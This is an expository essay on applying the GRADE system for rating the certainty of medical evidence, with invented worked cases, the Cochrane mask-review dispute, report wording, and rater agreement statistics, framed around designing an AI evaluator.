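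A common statistic, I², estimates the percentage of variation between results that is not due to chance. It was 94.5% in the knee trials, even though nearly all of them found effects in the same direction. I² can be high because the trials are large and their confidence intervals narrow, so an evaluator should not rate down the evidence based on I² alone. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (Eachempati and Guyatt, 2026) discusses this common mistake.

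Before rating down, raters check whether differences between patients or treatments explain the variation. They should have written down a few possible explanations before seeing the results, including which group they expected to benefit more. An explanation is more convincing if the difference in effect also appears within trials, where randomisation has made the groups comparable. If the explanation is convincing, raters give each subgroup its own estimate and rating.

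### Indirectness, publication bias and rating up

Evidence is indirect when the studies answer a different question from the one the rater asked. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, advise against rating down only because the patients were somewhat older or sicker, since relative effects rarely vary much with such characteristics. Raters should rate down a level if the difference is likely to change the effect. For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid, but laboratory tests later showed the drugs were much less effective against new variants. A World Health Organization panel concluded that the trials had become very indirect evidence.

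Other common causes are outdated comparisons and substitute outcomes. In 7 of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers began enrolling patients in a control group after another trial had shown a better treatment existed. Substitute outcomes can justify going down two levels. New drugs for people with kidney failure first showed effects on calcium and phosphate in the blood, which are only remotely connected to the fractures and heart attacks that patients want to avoid. Bone density is a better guide to fractures, so it might justify going down only one level.

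Whether evidence is indirect can depend on who is asking. In a trial of more than 84,000 people, inviting people to a screening colonoscopy reduced bowel cancer by 18%, but many of those invited did not go. This is direct evidence for a government deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to have the test. One analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction from having the test.

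Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 stayed unpublished and 11 were published as if their results were positive. Raters should lower the certainty rating by one level if they know that sizeable trials are missing, and consider lowering it if all the studies are small and mostly funded by industry. They can also plot the studies' results against their size and look for a gap where small studies with poor results should be. This works best with at least ten studies, and a gap can have other causes.

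Raters can also move non-randomised studies up from low if they have not rated them down. They may add one level when a treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and two when the difference is fivefold, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain effects of that size. They can also add a level when the size of the effect depends on the dose, but this is riskier because a hidden difference can produce the same pattern. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the actual cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. The GRADE Working Group also allows raters to move evidence up when the likely remaining biases would have worked against the observed effect, but Core GRADE omits this reason.

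### Grading the four cases

The raters finally add up the changes, but they do not have to accept the total. CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, advises them to check the total against their overall impression of the evidence and adjust it if the two disagree. For the four invented cases, the steps give the following results, assuming that all the studies are randomised trials with no indirectness or publication bias:

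| Case | Target | Levels down for bias | For inconsistency | For imprecision | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Little or no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| B | Little or no effect | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 | Low or very low |
| C, threshold zero | Some benefit | 1 | 0 | 0 | Moderate |
| C, threshold MID | Important benefit | 1 | 0 | 1 | Low |
| D, fixed-effect pooling | Little or no effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | Moderate |
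| D, random-effects pooling | Little or no effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | Very low |

Case B goes down two levels, to low, because its interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Very low seems more accurate for an interval that wide. CLARITY Research allows rating down a third level when a sample is far too small, although its example was a single trial with very few events and an apparently large effect. Case B would have about 400 people in total, at most a tenth of the optimal information size. An evaluator that can rate down only two levels should at least apply the rule about uncertain effects. Otherwise, it will report that the treatment may make little or no difference.

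In Case C, the choice of target determines whether to rate down for imprecision. The interval, 55 to 5 fewer admissions, excludes zero, so it is precise enough to support some benefit. But it crosses the MID of 20, so it is too imprecise to establish an important benefit. If chance were the only problem and every effect had been equally plausible beforehand, the probability would be 99% for some benefit and 78% for an important one. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a real example with nearly the same numbers, a review in which corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 (52 to 6 fewer). Raters would go down a level with an MID of 10 deaths, but not with an MID of 5 or a threshold of zero.

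Case C also loses a level under either threshold, because the bias in its trials could exaggerate the benefit. Both ratings are valid, since one expresses moderate certainty of some benefit and the other low certainty of an important benefit. An evaluator that reports "moderate" without naming the target may lead readers to think that an important benefit is likely. The 30% relative reduction is at the edge of the range that calls for a sample-size check. Case C would have about 1,900 people, well short of the optimal information size, so a cautious rater might go down a level for imprecision even with zero as the threshold.

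In case D, the certainty depends on how the rater pools the trials. One trial found 40 fewer admissions per 1,000 and the other found 35 more, each with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of about 10.2. A fixed-effect calculation assumes that both trials measured the same true effect and differ only by chance. Pooling them therefore adds data about that one effect, and the standard error of the average shrinks to 10.2/√2, or 7.2. The interval is then 2.5 fewer plus or minus 14.1, or 17 fewer to 12 more. It lies inside the MID on both sides, so the rater finds no imprecision.

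But the two trials almost certainly did not measure the same effect, because their results differ by 75 admissions per 1,000, about five times the standard error of the difference. A random-effects calculation allows the true effect to vary between trials and estimates the average effect. The usual method puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 52, so the standard error of the average is √((10.2² + 52²)/2), or 37.5. The interval becomes 2.5 fewer plus or minus 73.5, or 76 fewer to 71 more.

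When two equally precise trials disagree this much, the random-effects standard error is half the distance between their results. Making both trials ten times larger would not narrow the interval if their results stayed the same, because the main uncertainty is about why they differ. Two trials also provide very little information about how much effects vary in general, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide.

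The fixed-effect rating is the dangerous one because it ends at moderate certainty of little or no effect, although both trials found important effects. The raters notice the conflict and rate down one level for inconsistency, but Guyatt and colleagues consider rating down two levels so rarely justified that Core GRADE users need not think about it. Their own illustration has a similar problem. In two of its four invented trials the risk more than halves, and in the other two it rises by 17% and 25%, yet the fixed-effect pooled relative risk is 0.74, with a narrow interval of 0.64 to 0.86. A random-effects calculation on the same trials gives an interval of about 0.41 to 1.30.

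An evaluator should therefore use random-effects pooling when trials clearly conflict. With this method, rating down for both inconsistency and imprecision counts the same disagreement twice, but very low certainty is still a fair rating of case D's evidence on the average effect. The evaluator should also report the conflict. If the raters had predicted beforehand that the treatment would help one trial's patients and harm the other's, they could consider rating the two groups separately, though a difference that appears only between trials is weak evidence that the patients' differences explain the conflict.

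### Disputes over GRADE's design

The head start for randomised trials attracts the most criticism. The BMJ's *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter about the Core GRADE series, objects that people use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials. Its example is breast cancer screening, whose trials it describes as randomised but effectively uncontrolled because the screened groups also received their own diagnosis and treatment. The example is weak because the letter concedes that GRADE is not formally applied to such screening. Raters can also lower a trial from high to very low if it has enough flaws.

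However, the letter identifies a real risk for AI evaluators. GRADE automatically starts randomised trials at high certainty, but an evaluator will lower that rating only if it notices a flaw. An evaluator that is better at recognising the word "randomised" than at spotting missing data will rate bad trials too highly. The longer prompt in the MedEvidence experiments, which ranked evidence mostly by type of study, did not fix this problem.

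Labels for non-randomised studies are unreliable too. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, note that even trained methodologists often disagree about a study's design, and that papers may describe it incompletely or wrongly. An evaluator should therefore check whether chance decided who received the treatment, rather than rely on a term such as "cohort" or "prospective".

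Some raters start all studies at high, then lower the rating after a detailed assessment of bias. The handbook of the CDC, the US public health agency, recommends this for non-randomised studies when raters use a tool called ROBINS-I. Guyatt and colleagues say these studies should end up with the same rating as if they had started at low, but they cite evidence that review teams often misuse the tool. Starting non-randomised studies at low is probably safer for an AI evaluator, because if it overlooks a hidden difference between the groups, it will still rate the evidence no higher than low unless the evidence qualifies for rating up.

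Starting observational evidence at low certainty has a drawback where trials are impossible. A review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues would rate this evidence up by one level, to moderate. Critics can reasonably argue that this is still too low for such a strong link, and that evidence for smaller but real effects of diet or pollution may never be rated above low. On such questions, an evaluator that follows GRADE strictly may overstate the uncertainty.

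The MID is contentious because it brings values into a rating of evidence. Raters can avoid this by choosing zero as the threshold, but only when the estimate is clearly not close to zero. Otherwise they need some idea of what effect is too small to matter in order to tell case A from case B. Zeng and colleagues also considered specifying a margin of indifference in advance, as researchers do in trials designed to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. People would still have to make the value judgement, but they would make it earlier.

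A small minimal important difference (MID) makes it easier to establish an important benefit and harder to establish little or no effect. A large MID does the opposite, so no single MID is cautious for both conclusions. It is better to fix a plausible range of MIDs before seeing the results and rate the evidence at both ends. If the verdict changes, the evaluator should report that it depends on how large an effect patients would consider important. Zeng and colleagues do not insist on setting exact MIDs in advance, but doing so matters more for an evaluator than for a review team, because the evaluator could otherwise choose whichever MID supports the answer it was already likely to give.

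Critics can also object to combining five kinds of problem into one level. Cases B and D can both be rated very low, but B needs a larger trial, while D needs an explanation of why the existing trials disagree. The defence is that patients and doctors need a summary they can use. The domains also overlap, as in case D, so five separate scores would not be independent.

The advice to adjust the total creates a more serious difficulty, because the same interval could receive two different ratings for imprecision, depending on the final rating the rater wanted. A user asked CLARITY Research about two large trials in which a treatment reduced deaths by 12%, with an interval from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase. A GRADE developer replied, favouring going down two levels for imprecision if there were no other problems. If the evidence had already lost a level for something else, going down only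 one might be better, to avoid ending at very low.

The developers regard this as a strength. CLARITY Research calls it a fundamental principle that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making them. That is sensible for experienced raters, because two minor concerns may together justify rating down one level, which a mechanical count would miss. But it is a bad model for an AI evaluator, because if the evaluator chooses a level first and then adjusts its reasons to fit, those reasons can't be used to check the level. The evaluator should rate each domain before calculating the total, and record and explain any adjustment to the total separately.

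### What to compute and what to specify

Some of these steps are arithmetic, some require reading the studies critically, and some are choices that no amount of evidence can settle. Divided up for an AI evaluator, they look like this:

| Step | A person specifies | The evaluator computes | The evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and target | Population, treatment, comparison, outcome, threshold and range of MIDs | Absolute effect and target | Whether the baseline risk is realistic |
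| Starting level | Which scheme to use | The level, once the design is known | Whether chance assigned the treatment |
| Risk of bias | How many flaws make a study high-risk | Share of weight from high-risk studies | Which flaws matter and in which direction |
| Inconsistency | Pooling method and possible explanations | Distance between results and overlap of intervals | Whether an explanation is convincing |
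| Indirectness | Whose decision the answer should inform | Nothing | Whether a mismatch would change the effect |
| Imprecision | When to go down two or three levels | Position of the interval and optimal information size | Whether an effect is implausibly large |
| Publication bias | Which registers to search | Lopsidedness of the plot | Whether missing studies are likely |
| Rating up | Whether to allow it | Size of the relative effect | Whether hidden differences could explain it |

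The calculations are best left to ordinary code. The models in MedEvidence often had the numbers but applied the wrong test to them, usually statistical significance. If a language model extracts the estimate and interval correctly and a short program compares them with the MID, the evaluator will always treat cases A and B differently.

The judgements in the last column are harder to automate. In an article for EBHC Conference, a group building an AI tool for Core GRADE argues that language models can help with technical tasks but cannot yet replace this kind of deliberation. Experts sometimes disagree on these judgements, so developers will need to collect several opinions before testing an evaluator against them.

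The choices in the second column should be part of the evaluator's input. If the prompt is only "Does this treatment work?", the model has to choose whose question to answer and how small an effect would matter, and it usually doesn't tell the reader what it chose. If nobody has supplied an MID, the evaluator can still give the estimate and interval and explain which verdict follows from which MID. In case A, it would report little or no effect if changes of up to 8 admissions per 1,000 are unimportant, and leave the verdict open if any of them matter.

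## Wording the report so that uncertainty is not read as no effect

An evaluator can rate the evidence correctly and still mislead readers, because most people read only the final sentence. "May make little or no difference" and "the evidence is very uncertain" are one certainty level apart in GRADE, but many readers will take the first as a tentative no and the second as no answer.

### GRADE's standard statements

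The current wording comes from Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*. The writer takes the certainty level, judges how large the effect is and looks up the matching sentence. For a treatment meant to reduce hospital admissions, the main options are:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
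| High | Results in a large reduction | Reduces | Reduces slightly | Results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | Probably results in a large reduction | Probably reduces | Probably reduces slightly | Probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | May result in a large reduction | May reduce | May reduce slightly | May result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

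Writers can use "likely" instead of "probably" and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". At very low certainty, they can also state the direction of the effect, as in "may reduce admissions but the evidence is very uncertain".

The first version dates from 2010 and came from work on summaries for patients. Early drafts had six size categories, based on the width of the confidence interval, and used different words for different reasons for doubt. For example, evidence rated down twice for imprecision got "we are very uncertain", while evidence rated down once for imprecision and once for bias got "possibly". The developers dropped both ideas because the certainty level already accounts for the interval's width and reflects doubt from any cause.

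Users later complained that the statements were too restrictive, so Santesso and colleagues held three workshops and, in 2018, surveyed 110 people. They reported the answers of the 91 who were not on the project. Of the 85 who answered a question about combining the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence, 84 agreed that a statement should do so. Respondents agreed much less about the wording. For low-certainty evidence, 57% found "suggests" unacceptable, 52% "likely" and 50% "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural. The developers had planned to revise anything that 40% or more rejected, but they dropped "appears" and kept "suggests". Some respondents pointed out that "may" can be read as "may or may not". Others preferred "the evidence is uncertain" to "we are uncertain", which they thought readers could misinterpret.

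For a result close to zero, 35% to 40% of respondents rejected the wording "does not reduce", and 20% rejected "results in little to no difference". Both wordings are still permitted, but an evaluator should avoid the first, because a reader who forgets the "may" in "may not reduce" will remember a definite claim of no reduction.

About 72% of the survey's respondents were methodologists, and 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Respondents judged whether sentences were acceptable but were not asked what a reader would conclude from them. Their answers show that specialists find most of these statements acceptable, but give little evidence about whether the public understands them.

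A more serious problem is that the writer chooses the size of the effect from the point estimate alone. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a quality-of-life scale on which a difference of one point matters. The estimate is 0.3 points better, with an interval from 1.8 worse to 2.3 better, and the certainty is low. They write that the treatment "may have little to no effect", although the interval includes both an important harm and an important benefit. They argue that the interval reflects only chance, so the certainty rating, which also covers bias and other problems, is a better guide to overall uncertainty. That is a good reason not to rely on the interval alone, but it doesn't justify reporting one size of effect when the data are compatible with several very different ones. Case B gets the same misleading sentence if raters stop at low certainty.

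Some of Cochrane's own guidance has been inconsistent. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews*, a 2017 guide for authors, contains a similar table but warns against describing imprecise results as "no effect" and suggests "we cannot tell from our results" instead. If the estimate shows an important benefit but the interval is wide, authors can add a sentence saying the treatment might make little or no difference or might do harm. The guide has no matching caveat for an estimate near zero, which is where case B needs one. It also tells authors to describe inconclusive results as "no evidence of effect", but calls that phrase misleading a few pages later.

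### How often researchers claim no effect

A survey of Cochrane abstracts from 2001 and 2002 found that 259 of 1,212 (21.3%) claimed, without qualification, that a treatment had no effect or that two treatments did not differ. *Claims of 'no difference' or 'no effect'* (Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues, 2020) repeated the survey on reviews from 2017 and found such claims in 36 of 460 Cochrane abstracts (7.8%) and 13 of 218 abstracts of other systematic reviews (6.0%).

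The improvement is probably real, but the 2017 totals exclude abstracts that claimed a benefit or a harm, including 90 from Cochrane. If the earlier survey included them, the closest comparison is 36 of 550, or 6.5%, so the fall was slightly larger than it looks. However, the 2017 figures cover only two kinds of claim. Marson Smith and colleagues also collected 71 other wordings, such as "does not affect" and "no more common", that most of a panel of six experienced colleagues found unacceptable.

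Reports of single trials seem to be worse. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined 50 trials from four leading medical journals whose main result was not significant. In 28 of the abstracts, the investigators concluded that the treatments did not differ, and in another 19 they put too much weight on the lack of significance. Only one abstract acknowledged uncertainty. The ORBITA trial, for instance, compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. The investigators designed it to detect a 30-second gain in exercise time. They found a gain of 16.6 seconds, with an interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42.0 more. Although this interval included a 30-second gain, they concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than the placebo did.

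Abstracts often describe uncertain results as showing no effect. An evaluator that reads them should take the estimate and interval from the paper and ignore its one-line conclusion, at least when the result is not statistically significant.

*Beyond Statistical Significance* (Persad, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2023) looked for the opposite habit, in which reviewers present non-significant results as meaningful differences. It found 139 such results in a search of 2,337 Cochrane reviews. Reviewers used words such as "may" in 47.5% of these cases and stressed the lack of significance in 19.4%. In about 27%, they claimed a benefit or harm outright. The study also measured how much of each interval lay beyond zero or beyond an MID. Some reviewers seemed to have overstated unimportant differences, while others had overlooked differences that could matter. The study doesn't count claims of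 "no effect", so its results can't be compared with the 7.8%. But 139 is a small number for so many reviews, most of which report several outcomes, and it suggests that reviewers still base their wording on significance most of the time.

### The dispute over the mask review

*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023), a Cochrane review updated in January 2023, pooled six randomised trials of masks that had 13,919 participants and counted laboratory-confirmed infections. The risk ratio, which is the risk with masks divided by the risk without, was 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Of every 1,000 people, 40 caught flu or Covid without masks, and the figure with masks was the same (interval 29 to 57). The reviewers rated the evidence down one level for imprecision, to moderate, and concluded that wearing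 masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference".

Many people took this to mean that masks don't work. Scientific American collected headlines such as "Masks Still Don't Work". Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, had already spoken to the journalist Maryanne Demasi, who quotes him in *Lead author of new Cochrane review speaks out* (2023) as saying of masks, "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop."

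Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, answered in March with Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She called "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation and described the results as inconclusive. According to Scientific American, she also said Jefferson's remark was "not an accurate representation of what the review found".

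Part of her case is that the trials compared people whom researchers had encouraged to wear masks with people whom they had not. In the community trial with the most weight, 42.3% of the encouraged group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the other group. If a mask halved its wearer's risk and protected nobody else, encouragement would cut infections by only about 16% at those rates of wearing, which is well inside the review's interval. The trials are therefore fairly direct evidence for a government deciding whether to promote masks, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to wear one. The wording "Wearing masks probably makes little or no difference" does not separate the effect of promoting masks from the effect of wearing one.

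Jefferson's defenders also have a good argument. Miller, Tuia and Prasad (2023), in *Interpretation of wide confidence intervals in meta-analytic estimates*, point out that the Cochrane Handbook recommends "probably makes little or no difference" for a trivial effect with moderate certainty. They looked at 20 consecutive Cochrane reviews with moderate- or high-certainty results whose confidence intervals were compatible with no effect, and judged that 19 used similar language. In one, on ultrasound and shockwave therapy for broken bones, the risk ratio for delayed healing was 1.25, with an interval from 0.50 to 3.09. Those reviewers also wrote "probably little or no difference", and Cochrane issued no clarification. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* calls the objection to wide intervals a new standard that critics applied only to masks. Trust the Evidence's *Cochrane U-turn on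 masks* alleges that Soares-Weiser acted under outside pressure.

The count of 19 is a little too high because it includes the mask review itself and at least three reviews that reported no *clear* difference or effect, which is a weaker claim. Miller and colleagues still show that Jefferson's team followed ordinary practice, but not that the practice is sound. The fracture trials are compatible with anything from half to three times the risk, so "probably little or no difference" is a bad description of them too.

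Whether the standard sentence describes the mask trials badly depends on the minimal important difference (MID). The interval runs from 11 fewer infections per 1,000 people to 17 more. If a change of less than 20 is unimportant, the conclusion holds. But for an infection that spreads through a whole population, 5 per 1,000 could easily matter. If every relative effect had been equally plausible beforehand, there would be about a 20% chance that promoting masks prevents at least 5 infections per 1,000, a 27% chance that it adds at least 5, and a 53% chance that the effect is smaller than that. These odds are close to those in case B. With an MID of 5, Soares-Weiser's "inconclusive" is the better report, and the standard sentence misled the reviewers.

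The review also contradicted itself. Cochrane's public summary, *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow…*, opens with "We are uncertain whether wearing masks or N95/P2 respirators helps", but later repeats "probably makes little or no difference". For flu-like illness, the abstract uses "probably" and the public summary uses "may", although both describe the same nine trials. Soares-Weiser apologised for the "we are uncertain" sentence and asked the reviewers to make clear that the trials had tested the promotion of masks. In June 2024, Cochrane stopped seeking changes, saying they would not affect the review's scientific integrity.

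"No evidence" was the least accurate of the phrases used. Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, identified about 300 studies of whether masks work, only 26 of them randomised trials. Jefferson and colleagues had excluded all the others. Excluding them is defensible because people who choose to wear masks probably behave differently in other ways. But an evaluator that does the same should report that the *trials* are inconclusive and that it did not consider other studies.

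### Low certainty is not a finding against a treatment

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating low certainty as a criticism of the treatment, when it is only a criticism of the studies. This mistake would be common with Cochrane reviews. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* reports that reviewers found the evidence insufficient to support or refute at least one treatment in 494 of 852 reviews published in 2010 and early 2011 (58.0%). They concluded that a treatment should not be used or could not be recommended in only 139 (16.3%), and even in some of those they may have declined to recommend it simply because they didn't know whether it works.

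GRADE deals with this by keeping the strength of a recommendation separate from the certainty of the evidence. A guideline panel considers the certainty along with the possible benefits and harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. It can make a strong recommendation from weak evidence, as health authorities did when they advised against aspirin for children with flu.

Case C shows why the strength of the evidence can't by itself determine whether a treatment is worth giving. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the treatment prevents 30 admissions per 1,000 people and a 50% chance that its apparent benefit is entirely due to bias. On average, it then prevents 15 admissions per 1,000. If an admission costs £3,000, that saves £45 per person treated. On these figures, a harmless treatment would be worth giving if it cost £5 but not if it cost £500, even though the evidence is equally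 weak in both cases.

Doron argues that officials promoted and mandated masks less because the evidence was strong than because they had to act in an emergency with few good alternatives. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the mandates were wrong, which also depends on how burdensome masks are to wear and how bad the epidemic would otherwise have been. Miller and colleagues observe that null findings are often enough for doctors to abandon a treatment. This is often a sensible rule for decisions, particularly for an expensive or risky drug, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to use it. But it doesn't justify reporting that the drug has no effect.

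People also dispute the ratings themselves when a policy depends on them. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe arguments for and against automatically rating down observational studies. Doing so can leave most of the evidence on a subject like masks at low certainty. A critic of masks may then present the low rating as a verdict against masks, and a supporter may dismiss the whole rating system. Both would be harder to do if the report gave the reason for the rating.

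An evaluator's report should therefore have no field that converts a low certainty rating into advice. If a user asks whether to take a treatment, the evaluator can report the evidence first and then explain separately how the answer depends on costs, risks and preferences. It should not mark down another model's answer for recommending something on weak evidence if the answer is clear that the evidence is weak and includes a sensible reason for acting anyway.

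### A report format for an evaluator

Most of these misreadings arise because one sentence has to carry several judgements. The evaluator can record them separately and write the sentence afterwards. Five fields are enough for a single outcome: the direction of the effect, its size, the certainty, the reason for any uncertainty, and the evidence that would change the report. With an MID of 20 admissions per 1,000, three of the invented cases look like this:

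| Field | Case A | Case B | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | No important effect either way | Unknown: benefit, harm or neither | Conflicting: benefit in one trial, harm in the other |
| Size per 1,000 people | 1 fewer admission (8 fewer to 6 more) | 1 fewer admission (60 fewer to 58 more) | 40 fewer (60 to 20 fewer) in one trial; 35 more (15 to 55 more) in the other |
| Certainty | High that any effect is below the MID | Very low for any conclusion about benefit or harm | Very low for the average effect |
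| Reason for uncertainty | No serious problem | Imprecision: only about 400 people took part | Inconsistency: the results differ by 75 per 1,000 for no known reason |
| What would change the report | Sound trials showing an effect of 20 or more, or an MID of 8 or less | A trial with at least 2,000 people per group | An explanation of the conflict, ideally from differences between patients within the same trial |
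| Sentence for the reader | The treatment makes little or no difference to admissions. | The trials are too small to show whether the treatment reduces admissions, increases them or makes no important difference. | One trial found fewer admissions and the other found more, and nobody knows why. |

The direction field does the most to prevent "uncertain" from being read as "no effect", so it shouldn't be based on the point estimate. A short program can fill it in from the interval and the MID, entering "no important effect" for case A and "unknown" for case B, whatever their certainty levels. The field should also allow for results in between. In the ORBITA trial, for example, with an MID of 30 seconds, an important benefit is possible and an important harm is unlikely.

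The program should look at the separate trials before the pooled result, or it will miss case D. Two trials whose intervals lie on opposite sides of zero are a good warning sign. This can happen by chance among dozens of trials, so the evaluator would still have to judge whether the conflict is serious.

GRADE's developers dropped words that depended on the cause of the doubt because readers would have had to learn what "possibly" meant. A separate field for the cause avoids that problem and keeps information that researchers need to plan the next study. In case B, a trial with 2,000 people per group, ten times the present number, would bring the interval just inside the MID if the estimate stayed the same. In case D, a larger trial that again averaged everyone together might add a third result without resolving the disagreement.

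The certainty field should always name the conclusion it applies to, because case C has a different rating for each threshold. If the system also records the evaluator's confidence in its own reading, that confidence needs a separate field.

When no usable study exists, the evaluator should enter "insufficient data" and leave the size and certainty blank. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant has a separate row for missing data, with sentences such as "No studies were found that reported [outcome]". Entering "very low" for certainty would make an unstudied treatment look the same as case B.

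Other software should read the fields rather than the sentence, because language models don't interpret such sentences reliably. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues had GPT-4o sort summaries as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, and it was 74.2% accurate, with a kappa of 0.57. Newer models would probably do better, but they don't need to infer a judgement that the evaluator has already recorded in the fields.

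The sentences can come from templates. Santesso and colleagues warn that applying their statements automatically produces monotonous text, although GRADEpro, the software for making GRADE tables, already drafts an editable sentence this way. Some monotony is acceptable in an evaluator's reports, because if every summary of a finding comes from the same fields, the abstract can't have "probably" where the public version has "may". The template should also name the intervention as the trials delivered it, so that a report on the mask trials would begin with "encouraging people to wear masks".

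Developers will have to test whether a judge fills in these fields correctly. They should also show the finished sentences to ordinary readers and ask them what the treatment does. If many of them answer "nothing" for case B, the wording has failed, even if every field is correct.

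## Collecting certainty labels when expert raters disagree

An evaluator that fills in the certainty field needs training examples rated by people. But experts who read the same studies often choose different GRADE levels, and a model trained on their ratings will learn the disagreement along with the skill. Before paying for thousands of ratings, a developer should find out how much experts disagree, why they disagree, and whether their ratings predict anything.

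### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement is misleading, because two raters who both call most evidence "low" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters grade the same 100 bodies of evidence. One rates 50 of them low, 30 moderate and 20 very low, and the other rates 60 low, 20 moderate and 20 very low. If their ratings were unrelated, both would choose "low" for 50% × 60% = 30% of the evidence, "moderate" for 6% and "very low" for 4%, so they would agree 40% of the time. If they actually agree 70% of the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

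Unweighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between "moderate" and "low" as much as one between "high" and "very low". Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. On GRADE's four levels, a one-level difference counts as a third of the maximum disagreement with linear weights and a ninth with quadratic weights.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is very common. Suppose two raters each find a problem with indirectness in 10 of 200 bodies of evidence, but only one case is on both lists. They agree on 182 of the 200, or 91%. Kappa's formula puts chance agreement at 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.05. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.90 for the same ratings. Kappa is low because the raters rarely identify the same problem cases, while AC1 is high because they agree on most cases overall. Agreement figures from studies that used different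 statistics therefore can't be compared directly.

### How well human raters agree

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their own reviews, on bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants), torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Two experienced reviewers rated each result independently, giving 111 pairs of ratings. In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength of Evidence*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) ran a test with more raters for AHRQ, a US health research agency whose review centres use an adapted form of GRADE. Eleven pairs of reviewers rated ten sets of results on antidepressants and arthritis drugs, first alone and then after resolving disagreements with their partner.

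The first three columns below show Hartling and colleagues' kappas, or percentage agreement where a rater gave every item the same label. The last two show Berkman and colleagues' AC1 values, which cover only randomised trials except in the bottom row.

| Judgement | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendons | Hip fracture | AHRQ raters, alone | AHRQ raters, as pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
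| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Raters in both studies had trouble judging imprecision. Hartling and colleagues struggled most when nobody had pooled the trials, because they had no single interval to compare with a threshold. Many outcomes also had no accepted minimal important difference (MID). In one result much like case A, the treatment made no difference to length of stay and the narrow interval excluded any important difference, but the reviewers could not decide whether the usual sample-size rule applied to a finding of no effect. Berkman and colleagues' raters also had difficulty with evidence that seemed to show no difference. Labels for "little or no effect" in older collections of ratings are therefore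 likely to be noisy, and an evaluator needs those labels to tell case A from case B.

Some of the higher agreement figures are less reassuring than they look. When judging inconsistency, Hartling and colleagues relied heavily on I², usually calling results inconsistent if it was above 50%. Raters who share a rule of thumb tend to agree even when the rule is a poor guide, as this one is. Berkman and colleagues gave their raters a quality rating for each study, which made it easier to agree on the risk of bias in trials. For observational studies, they did not explain how the original reviewers had arrived at those ratings, and agreement on risk of bias was only 0.11 (AC1).

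Berkman and colleagues found less agreement on the overall grade than on most domains, and agreement on the domains did not predict agreement on the grade. Agreement on the grade may be lower partly because disagreements accumulate across domains. If two raters agree on each of four domains 85% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all four only 52% of the time. The review centres could also combine the domains in their own way, so the same four judgements might lead to different grades.

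Hartling and colleagues' raters interpreted the lowest grade differently. Some gave "low" to any question with at least one study and kept the lowest grade for questions with no evidence at all. AHRQ's scale encourages this because its lowest grade is called "insufficient". A developer who imports such ratings would mix up "uncertain effect" with "insufficient data".

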